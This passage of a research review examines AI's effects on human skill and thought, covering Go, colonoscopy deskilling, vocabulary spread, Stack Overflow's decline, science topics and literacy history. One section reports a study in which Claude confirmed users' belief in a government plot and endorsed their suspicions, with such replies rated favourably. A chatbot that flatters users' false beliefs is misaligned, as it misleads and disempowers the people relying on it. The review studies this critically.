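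The reply is weaker for everyday arguments. People also learn to disagree in families, workplaces, unions and clubs, and the size of citizens' assemblies doesn't show how often that happens. The effect of AI mediation therefore largely depends on what it replaces. If a parish council replaced its monthly debate with an AI-drafted compromise, its members would lose practice at disagreeing that a national consultation never gave them. The effect also depends on the design. For example, the chatbot that Li and colleagues tested asked people to rehearse an argument they were about to have.

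No trial has measured whether groups deliberate better or worse after years of AI mediation. The Habermas Machine's virtual assembly lasted three weeks, and the groups never had to settle a new question without the machine afterwards. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, people did talk without the AI, but only once, minutes after using it. A council that had used a mediator for ten years might have learned from hundreds of drafts what a fair compromise looks like. But its members might never have written one themselves, which would be a problem if the system failed.

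## Field studies of learning and professional skill

Professional Go players have trained with AI for nearly ten years, longer than any council has worked with an AI mediator. Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround more of it than their opponent. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. The first strong program that anyone could download followed in February 2017, and professionals now routinely study with such programs. They still play tournaments without help, so their tournament games show how well they play unassisted. Archives hold the moves of games going back four centuries.

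### Better moves in Go

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. A superhuman Go program estimated the player's chance of winning after each move and after the move the program would have chosen. A smaller gap between the two estimates counted as a better decision. Professionals made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs arrived. They also played previously unseen moves more often, and those moves became associated with better decisions.

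A program rated the moves, so players who copied a program's habits would automatically score well. This is a smaller problem than it seems, because programs of this kind beat every human player, which makes their ratings a good guide to what wins.

It is harder to tell whether the players understand the game better or have memorised good moves. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *How does artificial intelligence improve human decision-making?*, also compared professionals' moves with a program's. Players improved mainly by making fewer and less serious errors. They improved most early in the game, when memorised sequences are most useful, and younger players gained more than older ones. In another paper, the same team found that professionals now spend less time on standard opening sequences and more on the later stages, where games diverge and preparation helps little. Some of the improvement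 may therefore come from memorisation, which leaves players more time to think later in the game.

Some evidence suggests that play has also changed beyond the opening. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) measured how tightly the stones on the board are linked. Since AI arrived, professionals have sustained more tightly linked positions than earlier generations did, close to those in the programs' own games. But beginners' games score higher on this measure than experts' games, because beginners get into confused local fights. A higher score therefore isn't an improvement in itself, and the finding is best read as a shift in style toward that of the programs.

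### Fewer ways to open a game

*The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025), the other paper by that team, studies variety in the standard patterns that Go players use in the corners of the board. It defines a pattern as the first eight alternating moves in a corner. Players developed these patterns over centuries, believing that each gave both sides a fair result. The data cover nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021.

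For about 15 years before AI, the four most popular patterns made up 8–13% of all those played. The share of the top four then rose to as much as 37%. One pattern that had almost never appeared before 2017 became the most popular and soon accounted for 18.7%. A broader index of concentration rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, which is like going from 200 equally popular patterns to 20.

*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) seems to contradict this. Beheim studied the first two moves of 118,348 games played between 1600 and 2024. Variety in these moves was lowest in 2012, before superhuman AI, and rose moderately when the programs appeared. The yearly rate of change in openings jumped in 2018 and then fell back to its earlier level, so Beheim calls the disruption modest and short-lived.

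Both findings can be true. The first two moves show little more than which points the players take first, and AI could standardise the fight that follows in each corner without changing those choices. A return to the earlier rate of change doesn't mean that players went back to their old openings, because the same thing would happen if they had settled on new ones.

Beheim's longer record shows that variety can also fall for reasons unrelated to AI. The earlier decline came as many small groups of players merged into a few large ones. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026), a review, concludes that attributing convergence to AI requires separating the program's effect from that of the networks through which it reached players. That warning is fair, but it applies less to the corner patterns, because their concentration stayed flat through years of internet play and then jumped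 just after a strong program became available.

A similar pattern appears among ordinary players. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) grouped players on an online chess platform by how much AI feedback they had received on past games. Groups with more feedback used a narrower range of openings (correlation −0.59). Keen players may both seek more feedback and favour the same openings, so the paper also compares the days just before and after changes to the platform's analysis feature.

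Whether this loss of variety is bad depends on what the players gave up. According to Choi and colleagues, the new corner patterns are better balanced than the old ones, so players had been wrong about some of what they abandoned. Twenty sound patterns may represent more knowledge than 200 of mixed quality. But if the programs evaluate a position wrongly, nearly everyone will now make the same mistake, like the residents who all copied one chatbot's vote.

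### Why Go suits learning from AI

A professional player who reviews a defeat with a program can find the move that caused it, because the program estimates the chance of winning for every alternative. She chose that move herself before she saw the program's estimates. She also can't leave the work to the program, because she must play her next match alone and her income depends partly on the result.

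She also brings a great deal of knowledge to the review, which matters because the programs recommend moves without explaining them. In 2021 the ten leading patterns made up 66.8% of those played by the top tenth of professionals, compared with 52.6% for the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues think this is because it takes a strong player to understand an unexplained recommendation and follow it up correctly. However, the figures only show who adopted the patterns, and strong players may simply spend more time with the programs. Still, this result is the opposite of the short-story experiment, in which the least creative writers gained most from AI ideas. A weak writer can use a good idea as it stands, but a Go player has to keep playing after the AI's sequence ends.

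### Colonoscopy before and after AI

Doctors who use AI often see its judgement while they are still forming their own. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI systems mark suspicious tissue on the screen during the examination, and across 20 randomised trials they raised the detection rate by about eight percentage points.

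In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors performed without AI after they had started using it. Four Polish clinics installed an AI detection system in late 2021 for a trial in which the date determined whether it was on or off, so the same doctors continued to do some examinations without it. The researchers compared unaided examinations from roughly the three months before installation with those from the three months after, excluding the first 100 examinations at each clinic after installation. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

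| Examinations | Number | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before it arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after it arrived | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, same period | 734 | 25.3% |

The doctors' adenoma detection rate without AI fell by six percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If AI caused the fall, these doctors were missing adenomas they would have found a few months earlier.

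The trial randomised which days had AI, but it didn't randomly assign patients to the "before" and "after" groups, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the difference. The authorities suspended Poland's bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from the waiting list for other colonoscopies. The number of these colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, and the additional patients may have been less likely to have adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues still found a clear fall after adjusting for age and sex, but the clinics hadn't recorded why 37% of the patients were having a colonoscopy.

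The examinations with AI add to this doubt, because their detection rate of 25.3% was also below the 28.4% that the doctors had achieved before they had any AI. If the system helped as much as the earlier trials suggest, and only unaided performance had suffered, the aided rate should have been higher than 28.4%. A change in the patients would be expected to lower the rate both with and without AI, although the fall with AI was small enough to be due to chance once the researchers adjusted for other factors.

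Budzyń and colleagues also conclude from these numbers that randomised trials could have overstated how much AI helps. After the AI arrived, the detection rate was 22.4% without it and 25.3% with it, an apparent benefit of about three points. But if using AI had already made doctors worse at working without it, part of that difference would come from their decline. Randomised trials could have the same problem, since the doctors in their comparison groups often use AI on other days. This is a serious possibility for any trial in which the same people alternate between working with and without AI.

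The fall was also uneven. The rate for the five women among the doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop that could be due to chance. Rates fell most at the two clinics where they had been highest. Budzyń and colleagues note that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Regression to the mean could also explain the difference between the women and the men.

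### Lost skill or lost attention

Even if AI caused the whole fall, three months seems a short time to forget a skill practised for decades. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when they had to decide without AI. In an earlier experiment, Troya and colleagues found that endoscopists' eyes moved less over the image when AI was on. The doctors found practically the same numbers of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, before and after, so they may mainly have missed less serious growths. But advanced adenomas were rare in both periods, so a modest change could easily have gone unnoticed.

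van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter that shares its title with the study, prefer to talk of skill reallocation. When a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and attend more to the rest. An endoscopist who trusts the AI to spot growths might take more care to expose every fold of the bowel. The Polish study didn't measure this, and it had no data on how long the doctors spent looking, so the idea remains untested. The letter recommends regular periods of work with the AI off, and separate records of how well staff perform with and without it. Separate records would be useful whichever explanation is right.

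Two other correspondents, Levartovsky and Kopylov, worry more about trainees, who may learn to look for the AI's marks and never learn to search as an expert does. They also note that the study's detection rate leaves out a flatter kind of growth that is harder to see, so the true loss could be larger. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues agree that this is possible and call their study a source of hypotheses, not a definitive result.

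A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies between 2021 and 2025. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The trial measured the share of examinations in which doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres. Yuichi Mori worked on both this trial and the earlier study, so the two don't come from rival research groups.

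| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more while they had AI. Afterwards they appear to have kept more than half of the gain, but by then they were seeing older patients with more symptoms. Once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for such differences, the gain practically disappeared. The experienced doctors' results didn't change significantly at any stage.

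The Polish study estimated that the odds of finding an adenoma fell by 31%. A fall that large is unlikely for the experienced doctors in Norway, where the margin of error runs from a 24% fall in the odds to a 12% rise. The Norwegian result for the less experienced group is less informative, because three of the seven doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the studies' results differ because of when they tested people. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days and with it on others, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. If AI mainly makes people pay less attention, they may recover once they know they won't have its help. Another possible reason is that AI never improved the experienced Norwegians' results. They may have largely ignored it and so never come to depend on it.

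The time between examinations also makes the Norwegian result harder to interpret. On average, the less experienced doctors did their final examinations well over a year after their first ones. If they would have improved with practice anyway, a flat result would hide some lost learning. This is less likely for doctors who had already done more than about 300 colonoscopies, because research cited by Pedersen and colleagues suggests that trainees' detection rates level off after that number.

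The same difficulty affects a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which Pedersen and colleagues describe. Unaided detection didn't decline after AI was introduced, and doctors who already found many adenomas improved faster than before, while those who found few did not. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this reassuring, but doctors can improve over three years for many other reasons. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. That study is a reason to keep testing doctors without AI, but it has too many confounders to establish that AI erodes their skill.

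### Conditions that go with gain or loss

The Go players improved, while the endoscopists at best stayed level. One difference is that a Go player chooses a move before seeing the program's evaluation, whereas an endoscopist sees the mark on the screen while still looking. The education trials fit this pattern. Pupils whose AI tutor asked them questions had to attempt an answer before getting help, and they did no worse once they lost the tutor. Barcaui's students, who had studied with ChatGPT, later remembered less.

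A Go player also finds out which of her moves were mistakes, but an endoscopist who overlooks an adenoma usually never hears about it, so she may not notice if her attention declines. Public deliberation is more like colonoscopy in this respect. A councillor who misses an objection to a plan may never discover it. If the plan goes badly, people will disagree about why, and no program can tell her which step in her reasoning made her less likely to be right.

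Incentives may matter just as much. Professional Go players prepare for matches they must play alone, in public, against rivals who have studied with the same programs. Hospitals seldom reward doctors for performing well without AI, and few employers test how well their staff write or analyse without a chatbot.

These differences all occur together, so we can't tell from these cases which one is responsible. Go also requires long calculation, while finding an adenoma is largely visual, and AI may affect the two abilities differently. The effect of order would be fairly easy to isolate. A clinic could show some doctors the AI's marks as they look and others only after they have finished a section of the bowel, then test both groups without AI.

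Good conditions for individual learning don't preserve variety. Go players had nearly ideal conditions, but their corner play still became more alike, especially among the strongest players.

The doctors in the Polish and Norwegian studies had all learned to examine the bowel before they used AI in the studies, and even the least experienced Norwegians had done at least 100 colonoscopies. When the AI was off, they could return to their older way of working. Doctors who train with the AI's marks on the screen from the first day may have no such habit to return to, and a study of people who trained without AI can't show how well these doctors would manage without it.

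## Changes in language, public knowledge and everyday AI use

Researchers could follow the Go players and doctors individually. To study how AI affects whole populations, they look for changes in what people say, write and post since OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Most of the world got access at about the same time, so there is no unexposed population to compare with, and many other things have changed since. Each study therefore needs another basis for comparison, such as words that ChatGPT doesn't use unusually often, websites it couldn't easily replace, or the trend before its release.

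### ChatGPT's words in unscripted speech

Early versions of ChatGPT used some words, most famously "delve", far more often than people do. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, looked for these words in podcasts. Unscripted speech is better evidence than writing that people have adopted the words themselves, because written text can be pasted from ChatGPT. The researchers collected 1.4 million English-language episodes from 2017 to April 2026 and used software to keep only unscripted conversations, which left 824,634 episodes, or about 737,000 hours of talk.

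To find the words ChatGPT uses more often than people do, the researchers had OpenAI's models polish thousands of human-written texts and counted which words became more common. For each of these words, they then built a synthetic control, a weighted blend of other words that ChatGPT uses about as often as people do and whose use had followed the same path before ChatGPT's release. The blend estimates how common the word would have been without ChatGPT. The table shows how far the share of episodes containing "delve" differed from that estimate.

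| Podcasts | 13–18 months after ChatGPT's release | Last six months of data |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample from all categories | +9% | −35% |

Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favours most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts, 13 of them clearly. Yakura and colleagues found no such rise when they repeated the analysis with 28 earlier dates in place of ChatGPT's actual release date, so an existing trend is unlikely to explain the increase. The method becomes less reliable over time because ChatGPT may by now have affected the words in the blend as well. Podcast hosts and guests are also self-selected and may read more AI text than most people.

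The use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024 and then dropped below its old level. By then it was notorious as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models had largely stopped using it. In the sample from all categories, the word had hardly risen before it fell by 35%, which suggests that even people who never picked it up began to avoid it. The use of less notorious words, such as "boast" and "meticulous", also rose but has not fallen back.

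Yakura and colleagues also tested whether people pick up words directly from a chatbot. In their experiment, 496 people played a picture-guessing game with an AI that secretly kept to one of two synonyms, for example "mug" rather than "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the participants described new pictures aloud without the AI. They used the AI's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 had noticed anything odd about its vocabulary. People adopt words from human partners to a similar degree. The test came minutes after the game, so it doesn't show whether participants would still have favored the AI's words a week later.

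### AI-favoured words in writing

Academic writing changed faster than speech. *Losing our Tail, Again* (Vanmassenhove, 2025) describes a study by Kobak and colleagues, which found that words such as "delve" and "crucial" spiked in biomedical abstracts after ChatGPT's release. The spikes were larger than those caused by the Covid-19 pandemic. But these counts include both words that scientists chose and words that software wrote for them.

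In *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange*, Fengming Liu (2026) examined everyday writing in 3.8 million answers on 170 question-and-answer sites, covering subjects from parenting to cryptocurrency. From the second quarter of 2023, a fixed list of 56 AI-favoured words was about 14% more common than its earlier trend predicted. To measure ordinary drift in vocabulary, Liu drew up 1,000 random lists of equally common words, and the largest rise among them was about 7%.

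The 14% average rise describes few of the communities well. On the third of sites where people edited answers least, AI-favoured words rose by about 29% compared with similar ordinary words, while on the most edited third they didn't rise. The difference follows how often authors revise their own answers. The same pattern appears among answers that nobody ever edited, so authors deleting ChatGPT's words is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Communities of careful writers may have used ChatGPT less, but Liu had no data on who used it.

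Vanmassenhove worries that, over the longer term, rare forms of language will disappear as AI systems learn from each other's output. In one experiment, translation software lost the French word *présidentes*, the feminine plural of "president", after repeated training, though people kept using it. English as a whole has been gaining words, growing by more than 70% in fifty years according to one estimate from digitised books.

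### Borrowed words and borrowed reasoning

Saying "delve into the budget" instead of "look into the budget" doesn't change a person's argument. The experiment with mugs and cups worked because the two words meant the same thing, so participants had no reason to prefer either. They would have more reason to resist a new way of weighing evidence, because it could lead them to conclusions they dislike. People also pick up words automatically by hearing them, but they have to follow a form of argument and apply it to a new case before they can adopt it. Yakura and colleagues leave open whether more consequential habits of thought spread in the same way as words.

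Some words carry a judgement. If a chatbot describes a user's partner as "gaslighting" her, and she adopts the term, she also adopts a claim about his intentions. This would count as belief offloading if she then interpreted his later behaviour the same way. Researchers studying borrowed language would learn more about reasoning if they tracked words like this one, which classify people or settle a question.

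A habit of reasoning borrowed from AI may also not fade the way "delve" did. People could drop the word because it was easy to notice. If everyone began to answer moral questions with a balanced list of considerations, the change would be much harder to notice, and so harder to react against.

### Whether people are becoming more alike

In *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, a review of research from several fields, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) argue that LLMs are making people's writing, views and reasoning more alike. They attribute this to a feedback loop in which people absorb the common expressions and mainstream opinions that LLMs tend to produce, then write text that is used to train later models.

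The evidence is strongest for expression. The review cites research finding that LLM-written texts vary less in style than human-written ones and reveal less about their authors, and that style has become less varied on Reddit and in scientific writing. College application essays written by LLMs resemble those of affluent applicants. On perspective, much of the evidence concerns the models themselves. They tend towards Western, mainstream opinions, and when researchers prompt them to represent a particular group, they often reproduce its average view and miss the disagreement within it. This would narrow public opinion only if people adopted these views. On reasoning, Sourati and colleagues warn that the popularity of step-by-step answers from AI may discourage intuitive or associative thinking. This hypothesis is reasonable, but testing it would require samples of how people reasoned before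 and after they began to use AI.

Some apparent evidence of convergence has turned out to be a measurement error. In August 2026, Fengming Liu reported that conservatives on Reddit had begun to write more alike after ChatGPT's release, while progressives had not. Liu withdrew the finding three months later in *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact* (2026). The original study used a standard method in which software converts each comment into a list of numbers and calculates how similar the lists are on average. With many versions of this software, long comments score as similar regardless of their content.

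Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, show how much text length can distort similarity scores. They cut the same comments to 10 words and then to 150. The longer versions scored as more alike, and the difference was eight times the effect in the original study. Conservatives' comments had shrunk from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022 and then stopped shrinking. Their similarity scores fell as the comments shrank, and when the fall stopped after 2022, it looked like a sudden move towards uniformity. When Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, which removed any real change in content, 81% of the effect remained.

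The difference between the two camps disappeared among comments of similar length. Length also explained an apparent convergence on technical Stack Exchange sites, where answers had become longer. The only finding that remained was that left-wing and right-wing comments became more alike between 2019 and 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

This doesn't refute everything in the review. Liu and Shu treat the earlier short-story experiment, in which writers given AI ideas produced more similar stories, as a real effect. Two political forums are also a small part of the internet, and nobody knows how many of their members write with AI. But convergence after 2022 is weak evidence unless the researchers controlled for text length, and even then AI may not be the cause, since convergence also occurred before 2022.

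### The fall in Stack Overflow posts

Programmers have used the website Stack Overflow since 2008 to ask and answer questions in public, where anyone can find the answers later. Weekly posts had already fallen from about 110,000 in 2016 to 60,000 in 2022. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, they fell to about 40,000, according to del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*.

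To separate ChatGPT's effect from other causes, researchers compared Stack Overflow with four sites that ChatGPT was less able to replace. Two were programming sites for Russian and Chinese users, who had no official access to ChatGPT, and two were mathematics sites, since ChatGPT was then bad at advanced mathematics. Six months after ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to these sites. The true effect was probably larger, because some Russian and Chinese programmers got around the restrictions and so posted less on the comparison sites too.

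The comparison stopped working after mid-2023, when good models became available in Russia and China and AI got better at mathematics, so later figures rest on weaker methods. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, estimate that by November 2025 the number of questions about 30 programming languages was about 80% below the trend of the two years before ChatGPT. This estimate includes the effect of anything else that drove people away from the site during those three years.

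### Whether the lost posts were valuable

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found practically no change in users' votes on posts. This suggests that ChatGPT did not mainly replace bad questions, since the remaining posts should then have received better ratings. People who had posted before also cut back more than first-time posters. Compared with the other sites, posting fell by a little over 20% among people with up to 100 earlier posts, by about 15% among those with more than 100, and by only 8% among first-time posters.

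Over a longer period, easy questions did disappear fastest. Han and colleagues used a language model to grade 54,600 questions about Python, the most common programming language on the site. The share of basic questions fell from about a third to 7%, while the share of advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. Four people had also graded 324 questions, but Han and colleagues checked the model only against the 124 on which all four agreed, so it may do worse on questions whose difficulty is debatable.

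Han and colleagues describe difficult knowledge as persisting, but the number of advanced questions may have fallen even though their share rose. If Python questions fell by the same 80% as questions overall, basic ones fell by about 96% and advanced ones by more than a quarter.

An easy question can also be valuable to others. Thousands of beginners may read one clear answer about how to sort a list, and newcomers can start contributing by answering such questions. But the site's years of answers to easy questions remain online, so the greater loss is probably in new subjects, where nobody has yet written down the basic answers.

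### Where the knowledge went

The missing discussion does not seem to have moved to Reddit, though some of it might have moved to other public sites. *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (Burtch, Lee and Chen, 2024) also found that Stack Overflow lost about a fifth of its activity within 15 weeks, but it found no effect on Reddit, as *Beyond Code* (2025) notes. Reddit activity should have grown if programmers had taken their questions there instead.

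Most of the questions programmers no longer post have presumably gone to chatbots. The person asking still gets an answer, often a faster one, but nobody else can read it, correct it or add a better solution. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that the company running the chatbot can still learn from the exchange, so knowledge that used to be public becomes private. That gives established AI companies an advantage over new ones, which have less fresh public text to train on. The fall in posts doesn't by itself show the loss of knowledge that the knowledge-collapse model predicts, since programmers may know as much as before.

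The evidence on Wikipedia is weaker. Han and colleagues cite studies in which growth in its page views and edits stalled after ChatGPT's release, especially on subjects that AI could easily cover, but this is much milder than what happened to Stack Overflow. The stall may also be partly due to Google, which was showing Wikipedia's information in its search results before ChatGPT's release, giving people less reason to visit the site and perhaps become editors. Losing editors would matter more than losing readers, because articles that nobody updates gradually become wrong.

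### Narrower topics in science

AI may also affect which questions scientists study. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; later accepted by *Nature*) analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI had more successful careers, but science as a whole concentrated on a narrower range of topics. Work that used AI clustered in areas with plenty of data and led to less follow-up by other researchers. Hao and colleagues conclude that AI mostly automates established fields and seldom opens new ones.

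The papers span several eras of AI, and many used older methods, such as software that classifies images, so the results are weak evidence about chatbots in particular. It is also unclear how much of the career advantage comes from AI, because ambitious or well-funded scientists may adopt new tools first and would probably have done well without them.

The narrowing could be good or bad. It makes sense for more scientists to work in data-rich fields if they can make the most progress there. But each scientist has a personal reason to choose a topic that suits AI tools, even if science would gain more from work on a neglected disease with few records. The writers in the short-story experiment were in a similar position.

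On Stack Overflow, popular subjects with plenty of data lost share and rare ones gained it, the opposite of the change in science. AI answers common programming questions well, so people stop asking them in public. In science, AI makes common subjects easier to publish on, so people move towards them. AI can therefore narrow or widen the range of topics in a public record, depending on whether people use it to contribute to the record or instead of contributing.

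### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

Conversation logs show more directly how people use AI when they make decisions. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at the time for Anthropic, which makes Claude. The paper calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically her own, or her actions conflict with her values.

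One example is a resident deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might wrongly tell her that the land is scrub, or pressure her into ranking jobs above wildlife. Or she might ask it to write her public comment to save time, and send the council a comment that doesn't express her position. In the last case her thinking is unharmed, but the council is still misled about what she wants.

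Someone's real values are seldom clear from a transcript, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for each kind of disempowerment. They had another version of Claude rate the conversations from "none" to "severe". Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these, Claude confirmed that the user was the target of a government plot. It more often agreed with what users already suspected than invented falsehoods. Severe potential for the other two kinds was rarer.

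Moderate or severe potential was more common in personal conversations. It appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those on health or on society and culture, and under 1% of those on software, the largest category. In many of the relationship conversations, people asked whether they were in the wrong or what to say next, then accepted the AI's judgment of their partner or a message it had written.

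The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief and often acted on it. In 0.018%, they had done something they regretted, such as sending a message Claude had drafted. These rates are probably too low, because few people return to a chatbot to say they regret something. At 100 million conversations a day, 0.048% would be 48,000 conversations.

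The automatic ratings add some uncertainty. They were within one level of a human rater's more than 95% of the time, but this is a loose test on a four-level scale. A program that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level unless the human rated it "severe".

### Users' ratings and the trend over time

Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations in which users had given Claude's responses a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a larger share of thumbs up than average. Those in which users had apparently come to believe something false were also rated above average. Those in which users had acted against their own values were rated below average, probably because these users had realised that something was wrong. Developers can't learn from ratings about mistakes that users haven't noticed, which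 supports Denton and colleagues' criticism of training AI on immediate approval. But the ratings don't show that people prefer to be misled, since nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply.

In the same data, disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. This was partly because people discussed personal subjects more, but the rate also rose within those subjects. New Claude models came out shortly before the sharp rise, but the rise lasted several months, longer than a change of model alone would explain. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude. The group of people who leave ratings may also have changed, since fewer people complain about bad code as AI makes fewer basic mistakes, which leaves emotional conversations as a larger share of those rated. Sharma and colleagues don't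 attribute the trend to any single cause.

### What conversation logs leave out

To protect privacy, the researchers analysed each conversation separately, so they couldn't follow anyone across conversations. They suggest that disempowerment compounds, because someone who acts on a distorted belief ends up in circumstances that reflect it. To test this, they would need to know what happened to people afterwards.

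A log also doesn't show what the user would have done without Claude. A woman whom Claude encourages to leave her partner might otherwise have heard the same advice from her sister, or might have stayed in a dangerous home. The study measured only potential and actual harm, not how often Claude helped people see their situation more clearly or put into words what they already believed.

The study's definition of disempowerment doesn't include reasoning ability. Sharma and colleagues count the loss of a skill as disempowering only if the person needs it to see the world accurately or to judge and act by their own values. A single log wouldn't reveal such a loss. Two people might each ask Claude to write their difficult messages for a year, and one might learn to write her own by studying the drafts while the other loses the ability. If both then stopped asking, researchers couldn't tell from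 the logs which had learned and which had moved to another chatbot.

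## Comparisons with earlier communication and thinking tools

Chatbots are too new to show how a tool changes thinking over decades, so researchers have to study much older tools, such as writing, printing, television and the pocket calculator. These usually came with other things that could also affect thinking. People who learned to read usually did so at school, and the cities that got printing presses first tended to be large already. The value of a historical case therefore depends on whether someone has separated the tool's effects from the effects of whatever came with it.

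### Literacy with and without schooling

The boldest claims are about writing. The psychologist David Olson uses the term "literacy hypothesis" for the idea that changes in how people communicate, above all the invention of writing, explain much of how thought and society have changed. *The Consequences of Literacy* (Goody and Watt, 1963), the best-known version of this hypothesis, argues that the alphabet helped people separate myth from history and develop formal logic. Goody's explanation, reproduced in New Learning Online's *Goody on the Differences between Orality and Literacy*, is that writing preserves words so that people can examine them. For example, readers can check for a contradiction by comparing two passages, instead of relying on their memory of what a speaker said.

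Walter Ong, a scholar of literature and religion, wrote that writing takes ideas out of "the arena where human beings struggle with one another", a phrase quoted in Longreads' *Is the Decline of Reading Poisoning Our Politics* (2025). Readers can then judge a claim alone and more impartially. As the Longreads title suggests, some people now ask whether a decline in reading could deprive democracies of the critical thinking they need. In *The Alphabetic Mind*, Havelock (1986) claimed that the alphabet changed even what Greeks could think, though he thought this took 300 to 400 years.

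Much else changed in Greece during those centuries, including its politics and trade, so the Greek case can't show what writing did by itself. Psychologists who tested living people had a similar problem, because nearly all the readers in their studies had also been to school.

Scribner and Cole (1978), in *Literacy without Schooling*, separated the effects of literacy from those of schooling by studying the Vai of Liberia. The Vai had invented their own script about 150 years earlier, and 20–25% of Vai men could read it. They learned it from one another, without schools or professional teachers, and used it for letters, business accounts and lists of who had given what at a funeral. Scribner and Cole gave tests and questionnaires to more than 700 adults. People with more schooling did better at tasks such as sorting objects and reasoning from verbal premises. People who could read the Vai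 script did no better on these tasks than people who couldn't read at all.

Scribner and Cole then looked for smaller effects tied to how the Vai used writing. They taught people a simple board game and asked them to explain it to someone who had never seen it. Men who knew the script gave much fuller explanations, both in person and in a dictated letter. They often began by saying what kind of thing they were about to describe, as is usual in Vai letters. The script has no spaces between words, so readers have to piece words together from syllables. Advanced readers were better than anyone else at understanding sentences spoken one syllable at a time.

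The study did not randomly assign men to learn the script, so those who learned it may have differed from the others to begin with. But such differences would more easily produce a false benefit than hide a real one, and the study found no general benefit. The study is good evidence that learning to read doesn't by itself make a person more logical. It is weaker evidence against Goody, whose argument was largely about societies. Written records let later generations find mistakes in earlier beliefs, which could improve how a society forms its beliefs even if no reader became cleverer. The Vai also used writing for only a few purposes, and Scribner and Cole expected broader skills to develop where people use it for many.

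If AI resembles the Vai script, researchers should look for its effects on skills closely tied to the tasks people use it for. Someone who has a chatbot write all her letters may get worse at explaining things to people who aren't in the room, while her general reasoning stays the same.

### Printing, trade and witch-hunting

In her classic book *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979), the historian Elizabeth Eisenstein argued that printing helped make modern science possible. Before printing, scribes added new errors with each copy, and scholars often had to travel to compare manuscripts. Printing gave distant readers the same text, tables and maps. Readers could report mistakes to the printer, who could correct them in the next edition. An astronomer could also compare far more earlier observations without leaving home.

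In *The Nature of the Book* (1998), Adrian Johns disputed the idea that the press itself made books trustworthy. He pointed out that early printed books were often pirated or full of errors, and that readers had good reason to distrust them. He argued that printing became reliable because printers, booksellers and learned societies spent generations working out rules and building reputations.

Cheap printed copies also helped spread a theory that witches belonged to a satanic conspiracy. The theory was older than the press but had mostly circulated among theologians and inquisitors. In 1487 the friar Heinrich Kramer published *Malleus Maleficarum*, a manual that combined the theory with practical instructions for interrogating and convicting suspects. European courts prosecuted about 90,000 people for witchcraft between 1450 and 1750 and executed about half of them.

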